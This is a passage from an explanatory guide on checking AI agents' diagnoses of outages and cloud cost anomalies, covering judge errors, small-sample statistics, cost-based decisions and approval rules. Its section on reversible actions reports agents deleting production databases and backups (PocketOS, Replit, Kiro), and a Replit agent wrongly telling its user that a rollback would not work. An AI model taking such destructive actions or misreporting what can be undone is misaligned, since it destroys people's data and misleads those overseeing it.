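Ghosh and colleagues had two experts check Diviner's automated judge by rating investigations without seeing the judge's scores or knowing which configuration of the agent had produced each investigation. The two settled their disagreements before the researchers compared the experts' ratings with the judge's. The researchers published no agreement rate, so outsiders can't tell how much the judge's errors affect Diviner's 45% figure.

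A team that does measure its judge can correct for these errors. Suppose the judge passes 95% of right diagnoses and 20% of wrong ones. An agent that is right 60% of the time would get a measured accuracy of:

0.95 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 65%

An agent that is right only 30% of the time would score 42.5%, so this judge overstates the weaker agent's accuracy by more. The team recovers the true accuracy by subtracting 0.20 from the measured figure and dividing the result by 0.95 − 0.20. For the first agent, this gives (0.65 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 60%.

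Human graders can share blind spots too. Two raters scored ten ARGUS reports on correctness, evidence and the usefulness of the proposed fixes, and agreed on 25 of the 30 grades. A practising on-call engineer then settled the five disagreements and changed four grades where both raters had given full marks. In one report, ARGUS recommended checking the connection to a password store that appeared nowhere in its evidence.

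The team should grade the evidence separately from the cause. *TriFleetRCA* reports that, for a fault that blocked network name lookups, the model identified the cause in all five runs but cited the wrong evidence every time. An engineer following the citations would have looked at the wrong object.

A service's recovery is weak evidence that an agent diagnosed the failure correctly, because agents in SREGym often repaired failures they had misdiagnosed. Clark and colleagues report that one version of Stratus succeeded in 89% of repairs after a correct diagnosis and in 62% after a wrong one. If an agent with these repair rates diagnoses half its cases correctly, a successful repair raises the probability that its diagnosis was right only from 50% to 59%.

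### What a small sample can prove

An agent that gets 18 of 20 incidents right has an observed accuracy of 90%, but its accuracy over many incidents could be quite different. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range. For an observed share p among n cases, its ends are:

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With p = 0.9 and n = 20, the formula becomes (0.996 ± 0.163) / 1.192, which gives a range of 70% to 97%. More cases narrow it:

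| Correct diagnoses | Observed accuracy | 95% Wilson interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83% to 94% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 93% |

ARGUS named the correct root cause in all ten of its test scenarios, so the first row applies to it, but only for faults like those its developers injected.

A perfect record is weaker evidence than it looks, because 30 cases without an error still leave room for an error rate near 10%. An agent that is wrong 10% of the time has about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of getting 30 cases right in a row. Dividing three by the number of error-free cases gives a rough upper limit on the error rate, so a team would need about 300 such cases to bring the limit down to 1%.

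The average also depends on the mix of faults, as GPT-5's results on TrainTicket showed, so the team should report each fault type separately, even though the samples become very small. Suppose 15 of the 20 incidents were faulty deployments, and the agent diagnosed them all correctly. The other five were cases of exhausted resources, and it got three right. Three out of five gives an interval of 23% to 88%, which is hardly better than having no record for that type.

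### From a good record to trust in the next diagnosis

A team that relies on an agent because of its record is making an argument with three premises:

1. The incidents in the record are representative of the next one.
2. The labels that mark past diagnoses as right or wrong are correct.
3. Conditions haven't changed since the team measured the agent.

If all three hold, the next diagnosis is about as likely to be right as the earlier ones.

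The first premise is doubtful because the record probably lacks many hard cases. Like Diviner's 45%, it leaves out incidents without a confirmed cause, and replay also favours incidents with complete saved data. A team can partly address this gap by including false alarms and publishing how many incidents it left out. But neither step helps with kinds of fault the agent has never encountered, and those may be the incidents where responders most want its help.

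Labels can be wrong because the agent influenced them. Azure's engineers could see CoreSec's attribution when they wrote their post-incident reviews, and Gaikwad and Pandey used those reviews to judge CoreSec. They acknowledge that they ran no blinded evaluation, but point out that engineers had measured the old system's error rate before CoreSec existed. They also report that wrongly triggered mitigations fell by 80% and complaints linked to wrong attributions by 40%. These results are good evidence that CoreSec improved on its predecessor, but they can't confirm that its error rate is below 1%.

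CoreSec's earlier answers also used to affect its new ones. Early versions used health summaries from neighbouring services, some of which drew on CoreSec's own attributions. After CoreSec attributed an incident to a switch, the summaries presented that switch as suspect in the next incident. This sometimes hid unrelated failures for hours, and the engineers removed those sources. To keep an agent's answers from influencing the labels, a team can have reviewers settle on the cause of at least some incidents before they see the agent's report.

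The third premise can fail without anyone noticing. A vendor may update the model, a tool may start returning less data, or engineers may move a service to a new database. Even changing the written instructions can matter. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, better rules alone more than doubled GPT-5.2's score. Diviner's developers have completed more than 100 cycles of updates to its diagnostic knowledge, so its older results partly reflect a version that Meta no longer runs.

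A team should keep a fixed set of past incidents and replay them after every change to the agent's model, tools or instructions. When the company's own systems change, the team also needs new incidents, because the old recordings don't include the change. The team shouldn't test an update on the incidents that prompted it. Ghosh and colleagues say that their early gains from updates don't yet prove that future investigations will be better, and that proving this would require testing the old and new versions on later incidents that played no part in the updates.

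The more changes a team tests, the more likely it is that a useless one will look like a real improvement. If ten useless changes each have a 5% chance of doing so, there's a 40% chance that at least one will. In the same study of GPT-5.2, removing a five-step procedure from the instructions raised the number of solved cases from 11 to 22 out of 78, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

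Even a sound record gives only a starting estimate for the current incident. Suppose the ticket seller's agent had been right in 90% of the cases where it blamed a deployment, or odds of 9 to 1. The engineer then sees that open connections stayed flat for half an hour after the 09:10 deployment. If she judges that pattern to be ten times as likely if something other than the deployment caused the incident, the odds that the agent is right fall to 0.9 to 1, a probability of 47%.

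## When to act on a diagnosis before checking it

The ticket seller's engineer might still be right to roll back the deployment when there is a 47% chance that it caused the outage. A rollback that doesn't help would waste a few minutes, but if she spent half an hour confirming the cause first, purchases would keep failing all that time. Her decision should depend on how likely the diagnosis is to be right, how much damage a mistake would do, and how long a check would take.

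### Comparing the costs

Let p be the chance that the diagnosis is right, estimated from the agent's record and the current evidence. B is the benefit of acting on a right diagnosis, H is the harm of acting on a wrong one, and V is the cost of a conclusive check, which consists mostly of losses while the outage continues. The engineer has three options, with these average values:

- Act at once: pB − (1 − p)H
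- Check first, and act only if the diagnosis is right: pB − V
- Do neither and keep investigating: 0

Acting at once therefore beats waiting when pB is greater than (1 − p)H. Checking first beats acting at once when (1 − p)H, the average harm from acting without checking, is greater than V, the loss from checking. The second comparison omits B because the responder gets the benefit of a right diagnosis whether or not she checks first.

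Suppose an online grocer loses $5,000 a minute during an outage. An agent names a cause, and p is 0.45, Diviner's rate of exact diagnosis. Acting on a correct diagnosis would end the outage 20 minutes sooner, so B is $100,000. A conclusive check takes six minutes, so V is $30,000. The check costs that much even if the diagnosis is wrong, because the engineer could have spent those minutes looking for the real cause.

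If the agent blames the latest deployment, the remedy is a rollback. A mistaken rollback would waste four minutes, so H is $20,000. If it blames corrupted data, the remedy is to restore last night's backup. A mistaken restore would wipe out the morning's orders, so H is $500,000.

| Action | Value of acting at once | Value of checking first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rollback | $45,000 − $11,000 = $34,000 | $45,000 − $30,000 = $15,000 |
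| Database restore | $45,000 − $275,000 = −$230,000 | $45,000 − $30,000 = $15,000 |

She should roll back at once but check before restoring the database. Restoring without checking would make sense only if (1 − p) × $500,000 were less than $30,000, so p would have to be above 0.94. Checking before the rollback is never worthwhile, because even a mistaken rollback costs less than the check. But if p were below about 0.17, she shouldn't roll back, because the average harm would exceed the average benefit.

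Nobody knows these amounts precisely during an outage, but rough estimates are often enough. With p at 0.45, the two options are equally good when H is about $55,000. Both decisions would stay the same even if the rollback did more than twice the harm she expects from it and the restore did only an eighth of the harm she expects from it.

She may also be able to reduce H. Suppose she could copy the live database in one minute, at a cost of $5,000, and use the copy to recover the morning's orders after a mistaken restore. If that lowered H to $40,000, copying the database and then restoring without checking would be worth $45,000 − $22,000 − $5,000 = $18,000, slightly more than checking first.

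The calculation compares averages, so it suits losses that a company can absorb. A company that might not survive losing its orders should be more certain than the calculation requires before acting.

### When the check can be wrong

Few checks are conclusive. If a check confirms a share s of right diagnoses and a share f of wrong ones, the value of checking first becomes:

psB − (1 − p)fH − V

Suppose the grocer's check confirms 90% of right diagnoses and 20% of wrong ones. Checking before the rollback is then worth $40,500 − $2,200 − $30,000 = $8,300, still far less than acting at once. Checking before the restore is worth $40,500 − $55,000 − $30,000 = −$44,500, so the engineer would do better to keep investigating than to run this check and trust the result.

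A confirmation would raise the probability that the diagnosis is right from 45% to 79%, but the restore needs at least 83% to break even. A check that also confirms 90% of right diagnoses would be worth running before the restore only if it confirmed fewer than 4% of wrong ones. A second language model that shares the agent's blind spots is unlikely to meet that limit. Restoring the backup to a separate test database might, because the engineer could see whether the errors disappear there without touching live orders.

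Azure operators told Gaikwad and Pandey that disproving a confident wrong answer takes them twenty minutes. A check that long would cost the grocer $100,000, as much as a right diagnosis could save. However, V includes only the delay the check adds. If a colleague needs ten minutes to prepare the restore anyway, a six-minute check during that time costs almost nothing.

### Which actions are safer to try

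The same diagnosis can lead to several actions with very different values of H. The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) counts an action as low-risk if engineers have a well-tested way to reverse it. Its high-risk group includes changes to a database's structure, broad policy changes and permanent configuration edits.

It also helps to ask how much of the system an action reaches and how soon its result shows. An action with quick feedback does less harm if it's wrong, because responders find out sooner. Common actions run roughly from safest to most dangerous:

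| Action | How to undo it | What it reaches | How soon the result shows | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reverting a feature flag | Switch it back | One feature | Seconds to minutes | Earlier damage remains, like the ticket seller's open connections |
| Shifting traffic to another site | Shift it back | The users who move and the site that receives them | Minutes | The second site becomes overloaded |
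| Adding capacity | Remove it | One service and those it calls | Minutes | Costs rise, and a struggling database gets more requests |
| Rollback | Deploy the new version again | Everything in the release | Minutes | Other fixes disappear, and damaged data stays damaged |
| Restart | Nobody can recover what was in memory | One service | Minutes, but the symptoms may return later | Evidence disappears |
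| Failover to a standby database | Difficult once the standby has accepted new data | Everything that uses the database | Minutes | Recent data may be missing |
| Deletion | Restore a backup, if one exists | Everything stored there | At once | The loss is permanent |

*Mitigate and roll back safely*, a short tutorial, gives the same order for three of these actions, with feature flags first, then rollbacks, then restarts. It offers no data, but its reasoning is sound, because turning off one feature disrupts less than reverting a release that contains ten unrelated changes.

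The order can change with the circumstances. *AI in SRE*, a Google white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, notes that moving traffic away from one cell (a unit of serving capacity) may be low-risk on a normal day but high-risk when the region is at its busiest. It therefore requires every tool an agent uses to offer a dry run, which predicts the effects of an action without carrying it out. The survey rates failover as generally low-risk for front-end servers that store no data, but a database failover has to preserve data and establish which copy is in charge.

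Whether an action can be undone can depend on how someone requests it. In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to the founder's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a single request also deleted the backups, and the outage lasted 30 hours. Abdelwahab, writing for the cloud provider Railway, explains that customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website, but a deletion requested by a program took effect immediately. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour window to deletions requested by programs.

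A responder shouldn't rely on the agent to say whether an action is reversible. In 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's production data and then told him that a rollback wouldn't work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data himself.

In that case the agent was too pessimistic, but the opposite error would be worse, because a responder might approve a deletion believing it could be undone. Requiring a person to apply changes gives some protection. In May 2026, the Railway user danniel-porto reported in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* that an agent had guessed that a crashed database's disk volume was corrupted and had replaced it. According to Railway's automated reply, his screenshots showed that the changes had only been drafted and then discarded, so the data was still there.

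Restricting irreversible actions can reduce harm even when an agent's beliefs remain wrong. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested how agents running on GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3 responded to false claims that their correct work contained mistakes. One safeguard blocked irreversible actions until the agent cited checkable evidence or the user confirmed a second time. This cut unnecessary corrections by about 72%, although many agents still accepted the false accusation. Instructing agents to find new evidence before reversing anything worked better against the false belief, reducing the severity of false confessions by about 57%.

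### The case for mitigating first

Many experienced responders mitigate first and diagnose later. Mace (2020), in *Generic mitigations*, written while she worked at Google, recommends preparing actions that help in many kinds of outage, such as a rollback, a traffic shift, extra capacity or a block on one user whose requests crash the service. Her argument has four premises:

1. Users suffer until someone mitigates the outage, whether or not anyone can explain it.
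2. Finding the cause takes time, and teams can't easily speed it up.
3. Some actions stop the harm even if nobody fully understands the cause.
4. These actions do little harm when they don't help.

If all four are true, responders should try such an action as early as possible.

Almost any outage harms users, but some harm them much more than others. Walcer, Guliani and colleagues conclude in *Lessons Learned from Two Decades of Site Reliability Engineering* that responders should accept more risk only when the outage is more severe. During a YouTube outage in 2016, Google's engineers tried a risky procedure for shedding load, which means reducing the work a service does so that it doesn't collapse. The procedure didn't end the outage, and it set off a cascading failure, in which one overloaded part brings down others.

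Agents that investigate incidents have weakened the second premise since 2020. Diviner typically produces a useful hypothesis in seven minutes. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that agents at Google spend about two minutes gathering recent changes and similar incidents before an alert reaches the engineer. An engineer who starts with that evidence has less reason to act blindly, but still has to judge whether the hypothesis is right.

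Mace qualifies the third premise herself. If a new release causes errors at one site, moving traffic elsewhere helps only until the next site receives the same release. Responders therefore need to know what kind of failure they face, even if they don't know its exact cause. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), rollbacks mitigated 15.2% of incidents and configuration fixes another 13.0%. The study doesn't show how often a rollback would have worked if tried, but responders used many other remedies too.

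The fourth premise is the weakest. Mace warns that far too many teams believe they have safe rollbacks and discover during an outage that they don't. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect rollbacks to become riskier as AI increases the amount of new code. Dozens of changes may separate the current version from the last good one, so a rollback could also remove a security patch. Papapanagiotou and colleagues recommend turning off the faulty feature with a flag instead, or having AI write a targeted fix. A flag is a good alternative, but a targeted fix depends much more on a correct diagnosis than a rollback does.

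Mace's argument is therefore strongest for practised actions that do little harm, which are also the ones the grocer's engineer should take without checking. For these actions, p should be the chance that the action will stop the harm, which can differ from the chance that the diagnosis is right. A rollback will still work if an agent blames the wrong change in the right release, but it won't work if the agent correctly blames the ticket seller's seat map and the earlier version also contains the seat map.

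*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) argues that agents should diagnose incidents by observing rather than intervening, because acting on a wrong diagnosis carries significant operational risk. In its tests on ITBench, a set of simulated incidents, the best agent of a common type found only 13.81% of the causes on average. If the grocer's agent were right that rarely, even the $20,000 rollback would do more harm than good on average. But newer models do much better on the related ITBench-AA test. The risk also depends on the action, and avoiding all intervention would prolong outages that changing a flag could end in seconds.

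### What can go wrong with a rollback

A rollback may not work. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), which examined how teams responded to software incidents, reports that a rollback can revert much more than the defect and doesn't restore all stored data. When a deployment had triggered an incident, teams deployed a fix slightly more often than they rolled back. In one case, the release contained only one change, which made it "safe and easy" to reverse. Small releases keep H low, and so does practicing rollbacks regularly, because teams then discover a broken procedure before they need it.

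Rolling back can also destroy evidence. The ticket seller's rollback closed the connections that engineers might have traced to the seat map. Before rolling back, they could have spent a minute saving the list of open connections and the code that had opened each one. If a fault affects servers separately, responders can instead take one failing server out of service and leave it running for study. Saving everything would take too long, so they should start with what the action will erase.

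Waiting can also deprive responders of information. *Failures and Fixes* describes a team that later wished it had rolled back, because doing so "would have fixed it and given information about root cause." A rollback can provide evidence about the cause, though it isn't a perfect test.

A third objection is that a rollback occupies people who could be looking for the cause. A large team can divide the work. Google Cloud describes an incident in which some engineers worked out the scope while others searched for the cause. An engineer working alone can roll back while an agent continues to query the system. This reply is weaker if the team stops investigating once the symptoms disappear.

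### Whether agents shorten outages

Agents that help responders act sooner should shorten incidents. Ghosh and colleagues report that at Meta, in groups whose experts had written diagnostic instructions for the Diviner agent, incidents took about 52% less time from detection to mitigation when responders had its help (95% confidence interval 45.7% to 57.9%). In groups without such instructions, the reduction was only about 0% to 10%. Engineers' estimated effort before mitigation was also about 15% lower with Diviner.

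These figures come from an observational comparison in which incidents were not randomly assigned to get Diviner's help. Ghosh and colleagues say that differences in adoption, incident type, staffing or telemetry quality may explain part of the result. Teams that write good instructions for an agent may also keep better records and have more experienced engineers.

A simple example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose an agent has no effect at all, and routine incidents take 20 minutes while hard ones take 120. If 80% of assisted incidents are routine but only 20% of unassisted ones are, the averages are:

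- Assisted: 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 120 = 40 minutes
- Unassisted: 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 120 = 100 minutes

The useless agent appears to cut mitigation time by 60%. More incidents would narrow the confidence interval but wouldn't remove the bias. Bias could also make an agent look less helpful than it is, for example if engineers asked for Diviner's help mainly with difficult incidents.

Google has better evidence than Meta that an AI-generated hypothesis can itself shorten an outage, though the effect is smaller. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report an A/B test of a tool that gives responders one AI-generated hypothesis, links to the evidence and suggested ways to verify it. The tool reduced mean mitigation time by 10%. An A/B test normally assigns the tool at random, so any other differences between the groups should be due to chance. The white paper doesn't give the number of incidents or a confidence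 interval, and the tool isn't Diviner, so the result doesn't refute Meta's figure.

An agent can help even if it's often wrong. Suppose incidents normally take an hour. In 60% of them, the agent gives a useful direction and saves 30 minutes. In the rest, it sends responders the wrong way for ten minutes. The average saving is:

0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 10 = 14 minutes

If each wrong lead delayed responders by more than 45 minutes, the same agent would lengthen the average incident. Its value therefore depends as much on how quickly responders can reject wrong leads as on how often it finds correct ones.

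Ghosh and colleagues found that an experienced responder may diagnose a familiar failure faster than the agent. To compensate, Meta recently began running Diviner on early alerts, before the symptoms are serious enough to open an incident. In matched incidents, the early investigation usually delivered its findings about half an hour sooner than one triggered by the incident, and in 40% of cases the findings were ready before that later investigation would have begun. Responders who have a lead when the incident opens have time to question it before they need to act.

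### When automation acts on a misreading

*Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses Boris Tane's proposal that agents should investigate alerts first, fix what they can and page a person only when they're stuck. Tane has founded a company on this idea. Hochstein objects that on-call work means controlling a running system, so companies would be handing that control to what may be the most complex software people have ever built.

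Automation much simpler than an AI agent has already acted on a misreading. AWS published a detailed account of one case, from its outage on 20 October 2025. The automation regularly tests the machines in AWS's Network Load Balancer service and removes from use any that fail.

That morning, while AWS was recovering from the earlier DynamoDB failure, network settings were reaching new virtual machines late. The testing system put some of these machines into service before their settings arrived, so some tests failed even though the load balancers and the servers behind them were healthy. The results switched between failure and success, and the automation kept removing healthy machines and putting them back.

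AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM. By then the switching was overloading the testing system and delaying further tests, which triggered automatic failovers between data centres. These failovers took more working capacity out of service, leaving some customers' applications without enough to handle their traffic. At 9:36, engineers turned off the automatic failovers. The healthy machines returned to service, and the connection errors stopped.

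The automation had treated a failed test as proof that the machine had failed, much like an agent that queries the wrong port and reports the service as broken. Removing one machine is low-risk, and engineers could reverse it. But the same mistaken signal triggered many removals, which together had a much larger effect than any one of them. AWS said it would limit how much capacity one load balancer could remove during such a failover. This kind of limit reduces the harm from a wrong diagnosis, though it doesn't make the diagnosis more accurate.

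Accounts conflict about a December 2025 incident involving an AI agent. The Decoder, summarising a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter, says AWS engineers let the coding agent Kiro change a customer-facing system. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior employee said engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue without intervention.

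Amazon blames user error, a role with the wrong permissions, and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or manual action. It says the event was extremely limited and affected only Cost Explorer, its cost-reporting service, in one of 39 regions. It rejects the newspaper's claim that a second incident affected AWS. In a reply to Reuters quoted by The Standard, a spokesperson called the disruption "brief".

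Both accounts of the cause could be partly right. Kiro may have decided to make the change and been able to do so because of its permissions. Amazon's statement doesn't describe what Kiro did, and neither account includes what the agent thought was wrong with the system. The case is therefore weaker evidence of a mistaken diagnosis than the load-balancer failure. Amazon responded by requiring a second person to review access to production systems.

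People can also act on an agent's misreading. In March 2026, Amazon said that one recent incident at its online store involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon maintains that AI wasn't the cause and that its systems let an engineer's mistake spread too far. It hasn't published the advice or the engineer's change, so outsiders can't judge whether a quick look at the wiki page would have prevented the mistake.

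## Checking an agent's explanation of a cost anomaly

A cost anomaly usually leaves more time for checking than an outage does. The online grocer lost $5,000 a minute while its site was down. If a company's weekly cloud bill is $3,000 higher than usual, the excess is about $18 an hour, so an afternoon of checking adds less than $100 to the bill. But a runaway program can add thousands of dollars an hour, and responders may then have to stop it before they understand it.

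When a website fails, its metrics change within seconds or minutes, but billing systems take much longer to add up what a customer has used. According to Control Cloud's *re:Invent 2026 on the AWS bill*, AWS began showing spending on some AI services within minutes on 1 December 2026, but exact figures for which user or role spent the money still take about 24 hours to reach its Cost Explorer service. An investigator therefore often starts a day after the change and waits another day to see whether a fix has worked.

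Unlike an outage, a higher bill can be a good sign. AWS notes that an anomaly may reflect growth in a new workload. It may also come from servers that responders added to end an outage. Someone therefore has to decide both what caused the extra spending and whether it is a problem.

Cost reports also tend to name a person or team. InfoQ's *AWS Previews FinOps Agent for Cost Analysis and Optimization* quotes two AWS managers who say the agent's summary contains the likely root cause and "the responsible owner". If the diagnosis is wrong, a team may be blamed for money it didn't spend.

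### How AWS's agent investigates

On 8 June 2026, AWS added AI-written investigations to Cost Anomaly Detection, which flags unusual spending. The next day, it released a preview of AWS FinOps Agent, which can start such an investigation automatically when an anomaly appears. (FinOps, from "finance" and "operations", is the practice of managing cloud spending.) Both products use the same investigation method, according to AWS's *Introducing AI-Powered Cost Investigations For Cost Anomalies*.

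AWS's *Investigating anomaly root causes with Amazon Q Developer* describes the procedure:

1. Split the change in cost by service, account, region and usage type to find where most of it occurred.
2. Decide whether usage or price drove it. A usage-driven change means more resources or activity at the same price per unit. A rate-driven change means similar usage at a different price, for example because a discount now applies to another account.
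3. If usage drove the change, search CloudTrail, the log of actions in an AWS account, for a matching event and for the user, role or automated process behind it.
4. If price drove the change, look for what shifted in prices or discounts.

AWS has offered the first step since 2024. It lists up to ten "root causes" for each anomaly, which are places where spending rose, such as one service in one region. The list doesn't show why spending rose there, which is what the later steps are meant to find out.

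AWS illustrates the procedure with an invented software company, where a cost manager gets an alert that database spending rose the day before. The agent traces the increase to a development account, in which a role called `rds-platform-deploy` had enlarged a group of databases. It reports that the account's daily database spending is about 12 times the usual amount, and concludes that someone set up a load test and never shut it down. The manager forwards the report to the team that owns the databases, and an engineer replies within 15 minutes that they forgot to remove the test.

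AWS wrote both the problem and the answer, so the example is not evidence of accuracy. It does show that the role and the time can come from the log, but only the owner can confirm that nobody still needs the databases.

### What the log can't show

By default, CloudTrail records changes to a system's configuration, such as launching a server, but not operations on data, such as reading a file from storage or a record from a database. AWS therefore says that an investigation can't identify who triggered a cost increase that came from data operations. Suppose a bug makes the ticket seller's website read the same seating plan a thousand times for each customer. The bill rises, but the log has no record of those reads. If an engineer launched an unrelated server that morning, the log does include the launch, and an agent looking for a matching event could easily blame that server.

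Price changes and growing demand may not leave an event either. If more people buy tickets and the system adds servers to handle the load, the cost rises without anyone having made a change.

Other limits depend on the anomaly's age and the agent's access to logs. Cost data for individual resources cover only the last 14 days, so for older anomalies the agent has to work with totals for whole services and accounts. Log entries expire according to the customer's settings, and AWS archives anomaly data after 90 days. In a company with many accounts, the bill arrives in one account while CloudTrail keeps each event in the account where it happened. Amazon Q Developer, AWS's AI assistant, needs a log that covers the whole organisation to search events in every account. Without one, it finishes the investigation with the data it has and tells the user what to enable.

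Even a complete log is often weak evidence, because the agent has to match events to a cost change it can date only roughly. AWS says the timeline is anchored to the day the change started. The parcel company from the earlier example deploys new software about 12 times a day, so its engineers would almost certainly find a deployment on the day costs rose, whatever the cause. Usage metrics can narrow the window, because many systems record them every few minutes.

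### How much of a bill one cause can explain

Suppose the ticket seller's servers run for 50,000 hours in a week instead of the usual 40,000, and the average price rises from $0.10 to $0.14 an hour. The weekly cost goes from $4,000 to $7,000. An agent finds a deployment on the day of the increase and blames it for the whole $3,000.

The increase has two parts:

- Usage: 10,000 extra hours × $0.10 = $1,000
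- Price: 50,000 hours × $0.04 = $2,000

If the price rose for a separate reason, such as an expired discount, the deployment accounts for at most $1,000, or a third of the increase. It accounts for less if some of the extra hours came from additional customers.

This split counts the extra hours at the old price. They also cost $0.04 more than they would have before, which adds 10,000 × $0.04 = $400, and the calculation above assigns that amount to price. The right way to count it depends on the question:

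| Question | Amount | Share of the increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much would the bill have risen if only usage had changed? | $1,000 | 33% |
| How much would the company save by removing the extra hours now, at the new price? | $1,400 | 47% |
| How much would the bill have risen if only the price had changed? | $1,600 | 53% |
| How much would the company save by restoring the old price now, at the new usage? | $2,000 | 67% |

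Both figures are less than half of what the agent claimed. The finance department may want the first to explain last week's bill, but an engineer needs the second to decide whether to undo the deployment.

There is one important exception, because extra usage can raise the average price by itself. Companies often get a discount by committing in advance to a certain amount of use, and pay the full price for anything beyond it. Suppose the ticket seller's discount covers 40,000 hours at $0.10, and further hours cost $0.30. The bill is then:

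40,000 × $0.10 + 10,000 × $0.30 = $7,000

The average price is again $0.14, although no price has changed. If the deployment added all 10,000 hours, it explains the whole $3,000, and the agent was right. The average is the same in both cases, so a checker needs to know how many hours the company bought at each price.

### The checks, in order

The first check is to **reconcile the total**, because explaining a wrong number is pointless. The checker looks up the same dates, accounts and services in Cost Explorer and compares the result with the agent's figure. AWS (2026) warns in its FinOps Agent user guide that the two may differ because of time ranges, filters or level of detail. The guide's standard permissions let the agent's users open Cost Explorer for this purpose.

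The checker should also make sure the latest days are complete, since a partly reported day looks like a drop in cost. Newer billing data can make this easier. *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026) notes that FOCUS, a common format for cloud bills, added markers for incomplete data in December 2025 and support for matching data to invoices in June 2026. Finally, the amounts the agent assigns to each cause should add up to the increase, and the report should list any remainder as unexplained.

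The next step is to **separate usage from price**, as in the example, and compare usage with demand. The ticket seller's server hours rose by 25%. If ticket sales also rose by 25%, server time per sale did not change, and growth is the more likely explanation. If sales were flat, something other than sales growth used the extra hours.

The third check is whether **the named event came before the increase and affected the same resources**. If usage metrics show that server hours began rising at 11:00, a deployment at 15:00 didn't start the increase. A deployment to the booking service also doesn't directly explain higher spending on a separate reporting database. It could have raised that spending indirectly, for instance by making the service send the database more queries, but then the agent has to show those queries.

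The event must also be large enough to explain the increase. A server that runs all week adds 168 hours, so a deployment that launched ten servers accounts for 1,680 of the 10,000 extra hours. The other 8,320 hours, equal to about 50 more servers running all week, need another explanation. The checker should save the data on individual resources straight away, before the 14 days run out.

The checker should then **ask the service's owner**, who may know about a product launch, a load test or a data migration that isn't in the logs. It's better to ask "What changed in your service on Tuesday?" before sharing the agent's explanation, so that the explanation doesn't influence the answer. The checker should also ask whether the company still needs the extra resources, because if it does, there may be nothing to fix even if the agent is right.

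The last check is to **measure whether and how far the cost falls after the fix**. The team should write down its prediction first. The ticket seller now spends about $1,000 a day, up from $571. If the price rose for a separate reason, removing the extra hours should bring the cost down to $800 a day. If the discount didn't cover those hours, the cost should return to $571. The size of the fall can therefore distinguish between two explanations that the average price could not. Otherwise, a team that expected $571 and saw $800 might decide that its fix had failed.

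If engineers make the fix on Tuesday afternoon, Wednesday is the first full day without the extra hours, and its costs may not be complete until Thursday. The team should compare Wednesday with an earlier Wednesday, because demand varies over the week. It should also check hours as well as dollars, since a fall in sales or the end of a scheduled job could lower the bill at the same time.

### What the FinOps Agent may send without approval

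The agent doesn't change a customer's infrastructure, as TechTarget's *AWS launches FinOps agent, expands Bedrock cost tracking* (2026) reports. It can affect other systems in three ways: by creating a ticket in Jira, a program for tracking work, by commenting on a ticket, and by posting a message in the workplace chat program Slack. AWS sets different rules for them:

| Action | Started from a chat or a single task | Started by a schedule or an anomaly |
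| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading cost data and logs | No approval | No approval |
| Creating or commenting on a Jira ticket | A person approves each one | The user authorises it in advance, when setting up the automation |
| Posting to Slack | No approval | No approval |

When someone requests a ticket in chat, the approver sees the project, summary and description before the agent creates it, and can catch errors such as attributing a cost increase to one deployment when it had two causes. An automation creates tickets with permission the user gave before the anomaly occurred, so nobody has reviewed the diagnosis when the ticket appears.

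AWS recommends that customers adopt automation in four stages. Investigating anomalies belongs to the first stage because it only reads data, while continuous monitoring and ticketing belong to the last. An automation that investigates an anomaly and files a ticket combines first-stage and last-stage work. The investigation is harmless as long as its result stays with the people who asked for it, but the ticket can send another team to work on the wrong problem.

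A practitioner quoted by InfoQ argues for requiring approval in the first few months, so that a team can see where the agent's judgement differs from its own. For Jira, a team can do this by requesting tickets only from chat. Slack posts have no approval step, but the agent can post only to channels that the customer has connected. A team could connect a single channel, read by the people who check cost reports, and have them forward the reports they find to be correct. The team can also limit the automation to anomalies above a threshold such as $1,000, which leaves fewer reports to check.

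### When the report blames the wrong team

A correct explanation of the cost can still reach the wrong people. CloudTrail identifies the user, role or automated process that made a change, but many engineers may share a role such as `deploy-prod`, and a scheduled job can keep running under a role long after its author has left. The agent matches accounts to teams using a list that the customer uploads, so a reorganisation can make its answers wrong. Jira's own settings, not the agent, determine who receives a ticket within a project.

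Better billing data should help with part of this. According to *The Two-Ledger Model*, the planned next version of FOCUS would let a bill show which person, workload or AI agent was behind a charge. But whoever used a server didn't necessarily cause its cost to rise. If the ticket seller's finance department had let a discount expire, the higher charges would still appear under the booking team's servers.

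Suppose the agent sends the booking team a ticket that blames its deployment for the full $3,000, even though the expired discount caused the price rise. The engineers might undo a useful release to save at most $1,400 a week. The finance department gets no ticket, so the company keeps paying the higher price. If the booking team finds out that it didn't cause most of the charge, it may take later tickets less seriously, even correct ones.

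Posting the accusation in Slack adds embarrassment because colleagues see it too. The agent can't edit or delete its posts, and it doesn't read replies. If an engineer answers "that wasn't us", the agent won't see the correction unless someone repeats it in a chat with the agent. The agent's memory can include the outcomes of past investigations, so an uncorrected mistake could influence a later diagnosis, much as CoreSec's earlier attributions did at Azure.

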